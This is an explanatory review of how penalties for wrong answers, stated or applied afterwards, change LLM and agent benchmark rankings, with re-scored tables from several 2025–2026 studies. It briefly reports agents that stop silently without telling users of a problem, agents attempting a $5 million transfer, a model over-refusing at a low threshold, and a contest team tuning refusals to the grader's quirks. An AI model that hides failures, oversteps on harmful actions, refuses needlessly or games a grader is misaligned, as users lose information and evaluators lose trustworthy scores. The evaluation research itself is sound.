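In an appendix to their paper on training with penalties, Che and colleagues re-scored published results for four groups of models. They found eight pairs that change places at a penalty below 2.3, and they call two of these informative. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39% at a penalty of 0.834. The passage doesn't name the models, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 fit exactly. GPT-5 had 23 more right answers per hundred questions and 27.6 more wrong ones, so the two models tie at a penalty of 23/27.6, or 0.834.

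The other pair comes from the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's 2025 article, where o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and a small GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong. These two change places at a penalty of 0.041 per wrong answer, even lower than the 0.08 from Kalai and colleagues' later figures.

The four models in the table above change places five times at penalties below 2.3:

| Model that falls behind | Model that overtakes it | Penalty |
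|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.16 |
| Grok 4 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.83 |
| Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.34 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.14 |

These are probably five of the eight. Che and colleagues list right-to-wrong answer ratios of 1.17, 1.00, 0.79 and 0.73 for four models, which are very close to the ratios for Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

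The number of reversals means little by itself because it depends on how many models are compared and how high the penalty goes. Che and colleagues accept that some reversals are inevitable and stress the penalties at which they occur. The two they single out both occur below 1, the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. GPT-5 is 9 points ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku with a penalty of 0.5 and almost 5 points behind with a penalty of 1, and few people are sure enough of how bad an error is to choose between those penalties. With a penalty of 1, though, both models score less than one that refuses every question.

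### Exam rules on multiple-choice questions

*Check The Scoreboard* compares ordinary marking, with one point for each right answer, with six alternatives from education. Its 31 models answered 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Three of the alternatives are negative marking and the two ways of striking out wrong options. The other three work as follows:

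- **Confidence-based marking:** The model gives an answer and states low, medium or high confidence. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6.
- **Probability allocation:** The model divides 100% among the options. Its score depends on the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth.
- **Answer until correct:** The model hears when it is wrong and tries again. With four options, it earns a full point on the first try, two-thirds on the second, one-third on the third and nothing on the fourth.

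Small changes in a prompt can also alter a model's answers. To measure this, the researchers kept ordinary marking but reworded the instructions, shuffled the answer options, or labelled them with numbers instead of letters. The table shows how closely each ranking on ARC matched the original one.

| Change | Rank correlation with ordinary marking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters | 0.98 |
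| Shuffled options | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Probability allocation | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Striking out options | 0.80 |
| Striking out options, with a penalty | 0.80 |

On ARC, negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the order of the models no more than rewording the instructions did. But ARC is too easy to test this well. Under ordinary marking, 23 of the 31 models scored between 95% and 98.1%, so two or three questions could move a model several places. On the much harder SuperGPQA, the published ranks under ordinary marking have a correlation of about 0.96 with those under negative marking and 0.99 with those under the reworded instructions. The penalty therefore seems to have a small effect of its own there.

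Some of the larger changes in rank may reflect the format of the replies more than ability. GLM-4.6 ranked 14th on ARC under ordinary marking and 7th under confidence-based marking, but 30th under probability allocation, where it scored half as much as similar models and Llama 3.1 70B scored zero. A model that handles confidence levels well is unlikely to be that bad at judging probabilities, so GLM-4.6 may have had trouble producing a valid list of probabilities. The rank correlation is calculated from squared differences in rank, and GLM-4.6 alone accounts for more than a third of their total.

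Scoring models by letting them answer until correct rewards a different skill, recovering from a mistake. On SuperGPQA, this method moved GPT-4.1 from 17th place to 4th and GPT-5.2 from 18th to 3rd, although three of the models were too slow to finish and have no rank. Its ranking also came closest to that of LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the models whose replies they prefer. In a follow-up on ARC with the GPT and open-weight models, its correlation with the LLM Arena ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for ordinary marking and 0.89 for asking each model to review its first answer once.

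*Check The Scoreboard* attributes this to users liking models that respond well to feedback. That is plausible, but votes are a poor guide to how heavily to penalize errors, because a voter who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident wrong one. The method also needs much more input, with a median of about 46,000 tokens (word fragments) per question on SuperGPQA, compared with 1,600 for ordinary marking.

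### Agents that stop without saying why

The credit given for a partly correct response can also change a ranking. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which use software tools for tasks such as booking travel or managing files. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs to go ahead. The other version contains a problem, such as contradictory instructions or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The main score is the percentage of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly.

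In 17.8% of the runs in which an agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. An agent might find that it can't rebook a flight as asked, for instance, and leave the original booking alone without mentioning the problem. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, because the user has nothing to act on. They then re-scored the same runs with half credit and full credit for silent inaction:

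| Model | Silent inaction (% of runs) | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6 | 59.4 (1) | 67.0 (1) | 74.7 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9 | 59.1 (2) | 61.6 (2) | 64.1 (5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.7 | 49.4 (6) | 57.3 (5) | 65.2 (3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6 | 33.5 (16) | 45.5 (16) | 57.6 (13) |

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.958 under half credit and 0.809 under full credit. Kimi K2.5 gained 24 points from full credit but rose only three places, because every other model gained too. Claude Opus 4.7 left the fewest questions unanswered, so it gained the least and fell from second to fifth.

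These changes come only from credit for silence, because no failure loses points. Three agents tried to make a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. The main score gives these attempts zero, the same as leaving a booking alone without explanation. Penalties for harmful actions might have changed the order differently, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any.

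### Three document-search assistants

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial assistants that search a customer's documents before answering. CustomGPT.ai, which employs all three researchers, sells one of the assistants. The other two came from OpenAI and Google. Each assistant answered the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times, using the same 1,000 documents. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4, but the researchers didn't tell the assistants about it.

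The researchers found that the documents lacked the answers to 18 questions. They kept those questions and scored any answer to them as wrong, even if it was factually correct. They reasoned that a company buys such a product to answer from its own files, and that an assistant that falls back on the model's memory might invent things when the files are private. Google's assistant answered these questions in 53 of 54 attempts and lost 4 points for each of its 33 correct answers. OpenAI's assistant answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times.

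The table shows how much this rule matters. The figures without the rule are calculated from the published ones, and all scores are points per 100 questions.

| Assistant | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, without the rule | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 4, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96.8 | 0.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| OpenAI | 94.8 | 3.3 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
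| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 11.1 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 77.7 |

Google's assistant led on accuracy, and OpenAI's led with a penalty of 4. According to do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's stayed first at every penalty they tried, from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 1, however, it led only because of the rule for missing answers. Without that rule, the two assistants would change places at a penalty of about 1.8.

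The rule also helps the researchers' own product, which would overtake Google's at a penalty of about 5.6 with the rule and about 13 without it. Their product still came last of the three at a penalty of 4, and they published their logs, so this doesn't look like simple favouritism. But 18 questions whose answers happened to be missing from the files had a large effect on the result, and the rule's value depends on whether a buyer minds a correct answer that isn't in the files.

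OpenAI's assistant scored higher than Google's at a penalty of 4, but the difference narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Access to documents made far more difference than the scoring rule. Without documents, the model behind OpenAI's assistant got only 28.6% of the questions right and scored −193.

### Why some rankings move more than others

The largest lead in accuracy that a penalty can overturn is the confidence threshold times the difference in how many questions the two models answer. The table gives this limit for five pairs of models, ignoring partly correct answers and the special rule for missing documents.

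| Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Threshold (%) | Extra answers per 100 questions | Largest lead that can be lost | Actual lead | Change places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 50 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 23.0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 74.0 | 37.0 | 32.5 | Yes |
| o1-preview | Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 65.8 | 32.9 | 37.0 | No |
| Google's assistant | OpenAI's assistant | 80 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
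| Google's assistant | CustomGPT.ai's assistant | 80 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 | No |

On a multiple-choice test with four options, negative marking has a threshold of 25%. A model that answers ten more questions per hundred than another could therefore lose a lead of at most 2.5 points. Models also rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU, which helps explain why negative marking made little difference to the order.

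How often a model abstains depends partly on whether the prompt mentions abstaining. Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 91% of the questions it could answer when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, and 51% when it did. But in a test by do Rosario and colleagues, Google's and OpenAI's assistants both had instructions to decline if the documents didn't contain the answer, and Google's almost never did. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though a limitation of its platform kept it from receiving the instruction.

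Changing the prompt can also change a model's answers. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.9% under ordinary marking and 79.6% under negative marking, which moved it from 28th place to 19th. Deducting points can't raise the score of a fixed set of answers, so the model must have answered differently. Rewording the ordinary instructions raised its score almost as much, to 79.4%. *Check The Scoreboard* uses a separate prompt for each marking scheme, so its correlations combine the effects of the scheme and the prompt. Che et al. and Liu et al. re-scored existing results, which isolates the effect of the scoring weights.

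A penalty has less effect on an easy test because it applies only to wrong answers. A model that gets 96% of ARC right can lose at most 1.3 points to a penalty of 1/3, and its rivals lose about as much. On the harder AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 lost 49 points to a penalty of 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku lost 22. The document-search assistants were wrong on only 2% or 3% of the questions, so without the rule for missing answers, only a penalty well above 1 reversed the top two. As models improve, a benchmark should become less sensitive to its penalty unless its publisher replaces the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did in version 1.1.

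### Comparison with ordinary ranking noise

Rankings would also change if a benchmark had a different sample of questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from each one and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. Each kept first place in about 30% of the draws, and the model in third place came first in 26%. Both leaders' plausible ranks ranged from 1st to 6th.

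The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, because it probably reflects chance as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate the excess at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across the 14 benchmarks, and at 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified. In 2025 the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, more than one model could plausibly be in first place.

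The changes at the top of AA-Omniscience are larger than this kind of noise. With 6,000 questions, Grok 4's 3-point lead over Claude 4.1 Opus in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, even if the two models' results are unrelated. Claude's lead of nearly 5 points on the index has a standard error of about 1.6. Both leads are about three times their standard error, so both are probably real. Rerunning the same questions also makes little difference. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models, the index had a standard deviation below 0.005, which presumably means half a point on its 100-point scale.

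The agent benchmark is much noisier. Liu and colleagues give 95% margins of about 5.5 points for the main score and treat the top two models as tied. Only one of these models succeeded on each of 71 pairs of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 35 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36. Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 33.5% with one program and 45.4% with another, a gain as large as the one it got from half credit for silence.

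The 17 models' scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and each score has a standard error of about 2.8. If those errors were unrelated, scores on two different sets of 263 task pairs would have a correlation of about 0.87. The correlation would be higher if the same tasks tended to be difficult for different models. Half credit for silent inaction gives a rank correlation of 0.958, so it probably changes the order less than a new set of tasks would. Full credit gives 0.809 and probably changes the order more than new tasks would.

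## Do models change their behaviour when told the penalty?

The crossing penalties in the last two sections come from answers that models gave without being told the penalty for an error. They show how the models answer by default, but not whether the models can adjust when the penalty changes. Testing that requires stating the penalty in the question. A student who leaves ten questions blank in an ordinary exam might leave twenty blank after hearing that errors lose marks, and the examiner couldn't find that out by marking the first exam more harshly.

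A well-calibrated model that follows a stated rule shouldn't score below zero on average at any penalty, since it can abstain whenever an answer is likely to lose points. A clearly negative score therefore means the model is overconfident or doesn't act on its confidence.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Kalai and colleagues' article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, proposes an "open rubric", in which each question includes its scoring rule. OpenAI's 2025 paper had suggested stating the points lost for a mistake, but the *Nature* version states a threshold and a reward for abstaining instead. At a threshold of 75%, the question is followed by an instruction to abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%, and a statement that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a mistake.

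They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to refuse every question. The table shows the scores in points per 100 questions, with ranks in brackets, as reproduced in Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The last column is calculated from the scores.

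| Model | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 | Highest possible share of attempts right at a penalty of 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 (1) | −150 (4) | 75 |
| Grok 4 | −17 (2) | −119 (2) | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 (3) | −101 (1) | 80 |
| GPT-5 | −31 (4) | −134 (3) | 77 |

At a penalty of 9, none of the four models got more than about 80% of its attempts right, although they were told to answer only when at least 90% sure. This upper limit follows from their negative scores. A model that attempts every question and scores S points per question at a penalty of λ must get (S + λ)/(1 + λ) of them right. A model that reaches the same negative score with fewer attempts loses more on each one, so it gets a smaller share right. Gemini 3 Pro came close to breaking even at a penalty of 3, but had the lowest score at 9.

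A model can abstain more when the penalty rises and still score worse. Suppose a model is 98% likely to be right on each of 50 questions and 40% likely on each of another 50. At a penalty of 3, it abstains on 10 of the uncertain questions and scores −10. At a penalty of 9, it abstains on 20 of them and scores −110. It was right to abstain more at the higher penalty, but it should have abstained on all 50 uncertain questions in both cases, which would have given scores of 46 and 40.

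Kalai and colleagues also tested a mitigation in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree, so it doesn't have to judge its own confidence. The chatbot that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have abstained under this rule.

How much the check helps depends on whether a model's errors vary. If a model gets a question right half the time and the penalty is 3, a single answer loses 1 point on average. If its wrong answers are always different, only a pair of right answers can pass the check, and the model gains 0.25 points on average. If it always makes the same mistake, a quarter of the pairs agree on the wrong answer, and it loses 0.5 points on average. The check tests only whether two answers agree, whatever the penalty, so by itself it can't make a model more cautious at a penalty of 9 than at 3.

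### Experiments that found little adjustment

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that models barely respond to a stated penalty. They gave 11 leading models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates changed little as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were among the least responsive.

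Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. Their framework, RiskEval, used GSM8K, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models rarely abstained, even when they expressed doubt. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, answering is justified only with at least 91% confidence, but the model's choice to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

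Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that the reward for abstaining mattered much more than the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, and began with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention. Under that scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty to 100 moves this threshold to 99.4%, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the abstention reward to 40 instead cut that share to 28.5%. Abstaining was then worth more than a right answer, so the model should never have answered, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

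Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A correct answer would have earned 4 points, an abstention earned 0, and choosing one of the remaining options lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. On questions it had consistently solved with the right option present, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at the three penalties. The other five models tested at all three penalties changed just as little.

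That result is weaker evidence than the others about whether models adjust to stakes. A model that notices the right answer is missing should abstain at any penalty above zero, so the size of the penalty shouldn't matter. The penalties were also mild, corresponding to thresholds of only 11% to 33% when a right answer earns 4 points. The test does show that models often fail to notice that no option is right, or choose one anyway.

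### Why the results differ

The four models in *Nature* may have responded because the note stated the threshold. Wang and colleagues gave only the points, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 9 means a threshold of 90%. The type of question may also matter. SimpleQA tests isolated facts, while Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used many questions that require reasoning, and a model may be less likely to withhold an answer after working through a solution. But GPT-5 mini barely responded to a penalty of 100 on PopQA, which also tests isolated facts.

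Moon's experiments suggest that the wording alone is not enough. Moon gave the *Nature* note, word for word, to twelve versions of four open-weight model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and to eight other models of up to 32 billion. The 500 questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA. In half of the tests, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

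| Model | No rule | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 1, with added line | Penalty of 9, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the twelve small models | 4 | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 10 | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |

The added line made the models abstain far more often, but raising the penalty from 1 to 9 had almost no effect, with or without that line. At 93% abstention, the small models had little room to abstain more, but Mistral and Qwen3-14B had plenty. Moon also ran four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. When the penalty rose from 3 to 9, their abstention rates changed by between −3 and +1.5 percentage points, and none clearly increased.

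Moon's results probably differ from those in *Nature* because the *Nature* study used much stronger models. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro barely responded to the penalty in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests. Nobody has yet tested the same leading models with both forms of the rule on both kinds of question, which would show how much the form of the rule and the kind of question each contribute.

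The studies' results differ more on abstention than on scores. When the penalty was high and the questions were hard, the models usually scored below zero, whether or not they abstained more.

### Following a threshold

A rising abstention rate is weak evidence that a model follows the rule. Moon uses a stricter test on individual questions. A model that refuses to answer a question at a threshold of 50% should also refuse at 90%, if its confidence in the answer stays the same. Across five thresholds, the small models failed this test on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one failed it on 40%. Some of these reversals may not be errors, because the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's confidence. Even so, a user could hardly rely on such a model to become more careful on request.

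A model can also be too cautious. Moon, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure. However, it and other large models did abstain more at higher thresholds.

A model can also score well without following the threshold. In Moon's test, OLMo 2 32B earned 33 points per 100 questions when the penalty was 3, but it abstained on 36% to 40% of the questions whatever the penalty. This rate happened to suit that penalty and those questions.

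### The effect of wording

Moon gave the small models the same 75% threshold in several wordings. They abstained 24% of the time when it was stated as points lost for an error, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. When the prompt mentioned no threshold and just told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained 55% of the time. Changing the wording had a much larger effect than raising the penalty from 1 to 9.

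Kim and Jung found something similar. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 9% of the questions it had previously solved when the instructions warned that there might be no valid option, and on 31% when the instructions mentioned only the penalty.

The same instruction can have very different effects on different models. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. They then tried a more detailed prompt that asked for a confidence figure, stated how answers would be marked, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, Gemini answered 71%, GPT-5 mini 56%, and Llama 45%.

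Zong and colleagues judge the fuller prompt mainly by whether a model withholds wrong answers and keeps right ones, which they check by making it guess after each abstention. By that measure, the fuller prompt did better than the simple instruction for all three models. But GPT-5 mini did worse with the fuller prompt under the marks that prompt stated, which again gave 0.4 points for an abstention. Calculated from the published rates, its score was 0.34 points per question with the fuller prompt and 0.45 with the simple instruction. Refusing every question would have earned 0.40. The fuller prompt made GPT-5 mini more selective than it was with no instruction, but the model still answered too often given the stated marks.

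### Splitting up the decision

To follow a stated rule, a model has to find an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on multiple-choice questions and got better decisions when they split the task into these steps or posed the decision on its own.

Moon tested the last step separately by showing each model its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was right, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means the choice changes exactly as the threshold requires and 0 means the threshold has no effect, the twelve small models averaged 0.04. This rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no real question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers, but its abstentions hardly changed with the threshold when it had to estimate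 the probability itself. Some models therefore seem able to do part of the comparison when given the probability, but not in an ordinary answer.

A simple program can also compare a model's stated confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues did this, counting an answer as an abstention if the confidence was below the threshold. The table shows the effect on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. They divided each score by 1 + λ before averaging so that the largest penalties wouldn't dominate the average.

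| Model | Average stated confidence (%) | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning version) | 76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |

All ten models improved but still scored below zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained far below zero because it was often very confident and wrong, and a threshold can't remove an error made with 99% confidence. GPT-5-nano improved by declining to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong, which is about the best one can hope for from a weak model on a very hard test.

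Moon first corrected for overconfidence. It asked each small model whether its own answer was true, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a realistic probability. When a program applied the threshold to this probability, the models answered 46% of questions at a penalty of 1, 17% at 3 and 4% at 9, and averaged about 18, 5 and 1 points per 100 questions. With the "I abstain" line and no program, they answered 7% to 9% at every penalty and averaged about 5, 3 and −5 points.

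The correction worked less well on a different dataset. When Moon calculated it from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions at a penalty of 3 and scored below zero. A company setting its own threshold would need to check the model's confidence on questions like those its users ask.

### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a prompt can't undo training that always rewards answering over not answering. Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers, as in Che and colleagues' study, and trains a separate model for each penalty.

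They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20 it stopped answering altogether, as Che and colleagues' models did.

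On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, they trained Qwen3.5-4B:

| Penalty in training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors but lost one right answer per hundred problems, so that version scores higher than the first at any penalty above about 0.2. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems and scores higher than the version trained with a penalty of 1 only when the penalty is above about 7.

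Mohamadi and colleagues also used the separate models in sequence. They sent each MATH problem first to the model most likely to abstain, and after each abstention they passed it to a model less likely to abstain. This gave 90% right answers with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, compared with 91% for a majority vote among 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty.

A single model that adjusts to a stated penalty would be more convenient, but it proved much harder to train. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty between 0 and 10 during training and stated it in each prompt. The model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

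Moon had mixed results with a different method, training OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the more lenient 30% threshold. After training at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But it had learned to respond to the threshold only in one particular prompt. When Moon asked for a reply of a few words, the model went back to answering 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

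### Reading a ranking with an unstated penalty

A leaderboard that applies its penalty afterwards, without telling the models, shows which model's usual behaviour best suits that penalty under that prompt. This is useful to someone who will use the model in the same way, without telling it how errors are penalised. It doesn't show which model would do best if told the penalty. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the order of the two depends on whether the question includes the scoring rule.

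The rest of the prompt can matter as much. Under the *Nature* rule with a penalty of 3, OLMo 2 32B scored 33 points per 100 questions in Moon's test and Qwen3-14B scored −50. With the "I abstain" line added, OLMo 2 32B abstained on 98% of the questions and fell to about 1 point, while Qwen3-14B abstained on 66% and rose to about 10. The models, questions and penalty were the same, but OLMo 2 32B lost its 83-point lead. Qwen3-14B's new lead of about 9 points is small enough that chance might explain it.

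The crossing penalties calculated earlier need the same caution because they assume that each model gives the same answers whatever the penalty. That is nearly true of models that ignore a stated penalty, but less true of those in the *Nature* study. None of these experiments includes Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon, which change places on AA-Omniscience at a penalty of about 0.54. Fable might keep its lead at higher penalties if it abstained more readily when told the penalty, but only a new run with the penalty in the prompt could show whether it does.

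## What does a penalised score reward besides knowledge?

A program that refused every question would need no knowledge, yet it would have come fourth of 36 models when Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues reply that no tested model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. That reply is reasonable for models on public sale, because few people would pay for one that hardly ever answers, but it doesn't cover systems that people build to win one particular test.

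### What to do about the silent program

Ranking a program that refuses every question above a model with a negative score isn't necessarily a flaw, since for anyone who accepts the penalty, no answers are better than that model's answers. The ranking misleads only readers who find the penalty too high or who take the score as a measure of knowledge.

One remedy is to deduct points for abstaining too. Like the AMC's points for blanks, this only changes the effective penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention loses 0.2, the ranking is the same as when a wrong answer loses 0.67 and an abstention loses nothing. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku would then have ranked above the silent program.

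A minimum attempt rate changes the scale, but it also forces weak models to guess. With a minimum of 50%, which would have excluded one model at launch, a model with good grounds for answering only 30 questions in a hundred would have to answer 20 more, on which it would lose points on average.

The least intrusive remedy is to report the results of a program that always abstains alongside those of the systems being tested. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention on questions about images and documents, does this. It reports accuracy on answerable questions separately from the share of unanswerable questions that a system declines, so this program gets 0% for accuracy and 100% for declining. For one method in the test, the best confidence threshold was one that refused every question.

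### Contest entries that mostly refused

Meta ran the 2025 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, on a benchmark of questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. A user might look at a sofa and ask what it costs on Amazon. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,000 participants and 5,000 submissions. A right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Contestants had to use Meta's Llama models, and many chose the 11-billion-parameter version, which got most of the questions wrong.

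*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that finished fifth. It added a filter to the organisers' example system that replaced doubtful answers with "I don't know", and it used none of the search tools the contest supplied. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checked each answer in several ways before giving it, and that came third in the first of the contest's three tasks. The table compares these entries and the winning team's with simpler systems. The rows come from different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little.

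| System | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' example system | 20.7 | 73.5 | 5.8 | −52.8 |
| Fifth-placed entry (first task) | 8.8 | 5.2 | 86.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama alone, in Chen and colleagues' own test | 25.0 | 59.6 | 15.4 | −34.6 |
| Third-placed entry, in the same test | 14.4 | 2.9 | 82.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama with a simple document search | 35.3 | 43.9 | 20.8 | −8.6 |
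| Winning team | 29.3 | 9.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 |
| Commercial system based on Google's Gemini | 58.2 | 38.7 | 3.1 | 19.5 |

The fifth-placed entry gained about 56 points over the example system, and a program that refused every question would have gained 53. In the team's own tests, though, the entry's filter removed 94% of the wrong answers but only 60% of the right ones, which raised the share of attempts that were right from 22% to 65%. Two other methods that Nakamizo and colleagues tried refused 80% to 85% of the questions and still scored below zero. A system that refuses most questions still has to pick out the few it can answer to score above zero.

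Chen and colleagues' results show the same thing on a smaller scale. With most of the checks removed, their system refused 95% of the questions and scored only 2.9. If the test had 104 questions, as their percentages suggest, the full system's score would be 15 right answers minus 3 wrong ones.

The winning team and the Gemini system have almost the same score, although Gemini gave twice as many right answers and four times as many wrong ones. Their ranking would reverse at a penalty of about 0.99. Someone wearing the glasses might prefer Gemini because it answers more often, at least for low-stakes questions such as those about sofas.

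A contest score also rewards knowing how the grader marks answers. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that came second in two tasks and first in the third. The team used a local grading model to train their system to refuse. They chose grading instructions that reproduced the contest's automatic scores, although they found this grading much stricter than that of human graders. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, and the grader rejects a quarter of right answers, the system would gain a point only 45% of the time and lose one otherwise, so it should refuse.

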